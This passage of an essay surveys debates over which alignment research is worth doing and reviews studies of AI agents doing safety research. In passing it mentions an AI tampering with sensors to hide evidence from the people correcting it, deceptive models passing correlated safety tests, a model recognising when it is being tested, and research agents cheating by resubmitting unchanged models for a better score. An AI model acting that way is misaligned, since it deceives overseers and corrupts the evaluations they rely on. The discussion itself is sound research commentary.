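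He also thinks that people flinch from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, realises that an AI able to tamper with its sensors could hide the evidence people would need to correct it. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She then tells herself that this work is useful marginal progress.

The selection argument is convincing even if easy problems are important. Wentworth grants that they could be the right ones to work on. The field would drift towards them either way, so the number of people who use a method is weak evidence of how much it reduces risk.

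Wentworth's stronger claim, that Bob's work is useless, has less support. He mostly takes it for granted and refers readers to other posts. Debate is also an awkward example for him, because debate researchers themselves discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments and have spent years working on it.

A critical review of the post argued that much of what Wentworth complains about is sensible prioritisation, since people should prefer problems they can make headway on. It also cited the researcher Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who he says often see a way into the hard problems. His evidence is mainly his own impressions, including of people at a theory conference.

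### Whether solving visible problems hastens deployment

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, worries instead that Bob might succeed. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, which is different from whether machine-learning researchers can judge an output. He expects leaders to delay deploying an AI system while a legible problem looks unsolved, but not to wait for one they don't understand. Solving the legible problems would then bring deployment forward and leave less time to solve the illegible ones.

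Suppose a legible problem will take ten years to solve and an illegible one twelve. If companies wait to deploy until the legible problem is solved, they deploy two years before anyone solves the illegible one. If extra researchers help solve the legible problem in seven years, that gap grows to five.

Now suppose companies would deploy after eight years whatever happened. Then one of the two problems would be solved in time with the extra researchers, and neither would be solved without them. So Dai's argument depends on whether leaders would wait. One commenter doubted it, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 knowing that it often recognised safety tests. Neither example is conclusive, since leaders might be more careful with a system they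 thought could cause a catastrophe.

Paul Christiano defends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on the grounds that people may need to learn to align current models before they can align much more capable ones. Dai replies that there may be even less legible problems that would be safer to work on.

In the comments, Wentworth was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't do something straightforwardly good because others might react badly. He worried more that people who solve legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and gave RLHF as his main example.

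Dai thinks the most valuable work is making illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. This is compatible with much of what Nanda's team wants, because a test that clearly exposes a neglected danger is a good proxy task and also gives leaders a reason to wait.

### Breakthroughs that nobody planned

Richard Ngo, the critic of shard theory, objected to the Google DeepMind essay in a reply beneath it. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before coming up with those theories, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. Researchers who insist on knowing will therefore avoid the work that leads to them.

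Nanda's team had partly conceded this in an appendix to the essay, which says that undirected science may well produce the most important insights and that some of the field should pursue it. Its members disagreed about how much of the field should do so. But the team thought that curiosity already draws too many researchers to such work, so an additional researcher would probably do more good on something practical.

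Even the essay's main example, the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, began because Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic was simply curious what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tests useful for confirming a discovery but not for making one. The essay suggests that his team can work this way because it has early access to new models and unusually good judgement about what to explore.

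Newton and Darwin are weak evidence on their own, because we mostly hear about the curious people who succeeded. The origins of RLHF, steering vectors and SAEs support Ngo to some extent, since all three came from people with much larger ambitions. But Christiano, for one, had a detailed account of how RLHF would lead to amplification and so to safe AI, so his example supports ambition more than it supports working without a plan.

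In a short reply to Ngo, someone, apparently Nanda, said he didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment. He thought limited approaches could still reduce the risk a great deal, while searching for a new paradigm might reduce it further or waste a lot of time.

Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's, pressed Ngo harder, arguing that the vast majority of progress is incremental. Ngo then narrowed his complaint, saying he was most critical of work meant to persuade politicians and less critical of engineering work that tries to make models safer. He accepted that such engineering might reduce the risk, but only if people got lucky, and he thought it could also do harm. He preferred science that would let people know in advance that a method would work.

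### How hard, how soon, and whether tools add up

Ngo also put the chance of catastrophe below 50%, which Shah found hard to reconcile with Ngo's doubts about engineering. Shah argued that a complicated situation where success is neither very likely nor very unlikely should offer many ways to improve the odds.

Suppose a useful tool triples the odds of success. A 50% chance rises to 75%, but a 1% chance rises only to about 3%. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard will therefore see much less value in any one tool than someone who thinks it is moderately hard.

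But difficulty alone doesn't justify dismissing partial tools. Starting from 1%, five tools that each tripled the odds would raise the chance of success to 71%. To reject the approach, a pessimist also has to believe that the tools don't combine like this. Wentworth seems to believe this, because he thinks there are bottlenecks. If safety requires solving one particular problem, and the chance of solving it is 1%, no number of other tools can raise the chance of success above 1%.

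*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) explains that developers can also go wrong when they combine many research results into one judgement about whether a model is safe. The results may share assumptions or methods, so if one is misleading, others probably are too.

For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is secretly pursuing its own goal. An honest model would pass each of three tests, and a deceptive one has a 20% chance of passing each. The model passes all three.

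| How the tests are related | Chance that a deceptive model passes all three | Chance that this model is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| A model that fools one fools all | 20% | 17% |

The error is treating the three tests as independent when they share a weakness. Each test was done correctly, and more tests with the same weakness would not help. This is a good reason to value a tool that works differently from existing ones, even if fewer people would use it.

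The remaining disagreement is about time. If very powerful AI is five years away, a theory that needs 20 years is no use unless someone delays the AI. One commenter on the Google DeepMind essay therefore urged researchers to consider campaigning for more time instead of settling for what they could finish. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a similar choice when it turned to policy.

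### What AI research agents can do

AI agents can now do some alignment research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures, including flattery, deception and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and trying them on a small open model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training, and the agents saw one another's results.

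For each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that each method closed. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. This discouraged agents from improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents.

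The contest was unequal because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. But agents can make 150 attempts cheaply, since they cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

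The agents also often used portable methods. Of their proposals for reducing power-seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly direct preference optimisation (DPO), the simpler successor to RLHF. To defend against jailbreaks, they combined further training with edits to the direction in a model's activations that controls refusal, a method closely related to steering. If a method has a clear paper and a standard test, agents can now read the paper and try the method within an hour.

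Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They add that some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which makes every attempt to fix them slow. Alignment could then improve more slowly than AI capabilities, which are easier to measure.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Agents were much worse at choosing between research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score proposals and made 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error for each model was about ten percentage points, so even the best result was slightly better than chance.

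The human figure of 77% also needs some care, because it applies only to pairs that remained after Baig and colleagues arranged discussions, kept only confident judgements and required a large difference in score. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

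If experts barely agree about which proposals are good, it is harder to trust anyone's judgment, including Wentworth's, about which problems are the bottlenecks, which is a point in favour of objective tests. But the benchmark can't show whether the preferences experts share are right. If selection has filled the field with people who like easy problems, a model could score well by rating proposals about easy problems highly.

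*IdeaTaste* (2026) has the same limitation. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four research areas with the work that people in those areas later published in 2026. The models matched the published ideas at only 18% of the human level. They could adopt a community's tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the specific approaches it pursued. Some of the unmatched proposals could have been better than the published work, though the result gives no reason to think so.

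### Whether automation favours measurable work

In the short run, cheap agents will probably push the field further towards measurable work. Agents need a score to optimise, so a laboratory that can run hundreds of attempts for a few hundred dollars has a strong incentive to choose problems that can be scored.

Parts of ambitious theory should also become easier. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, so agents could try to prove or disprove ARC's conjecture about estimating a network's average output, or search for flaws in a new debate protocol. Theorists would find out sooner which of their ideas fail, which is the kind of feedback Nanda's team says they lack.

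Choosing what to prove is much harder to automate. The proofs about logical induction follow from a definition, and nobody could have checked by computer whether it was the right definition for building safe AI. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make systematic mistakes about questions like this, and expect an AI trained on human approval to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes a similar concern, that AI systems will need to be good at philosophy before they can safely help with this research.

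No study has yet tested whether agents make ambitious theory more productive, but agents already change what an additional human researcher can usefully do. Agents are best at work like Bob's, where someone tries variations on a method until a score improves, so people who do it by hand will soon add little. People are still needed to design tests that track real dangers, as Nanda's team recommends, and to make a problem like Alice's precise enough for an agent to attempt.
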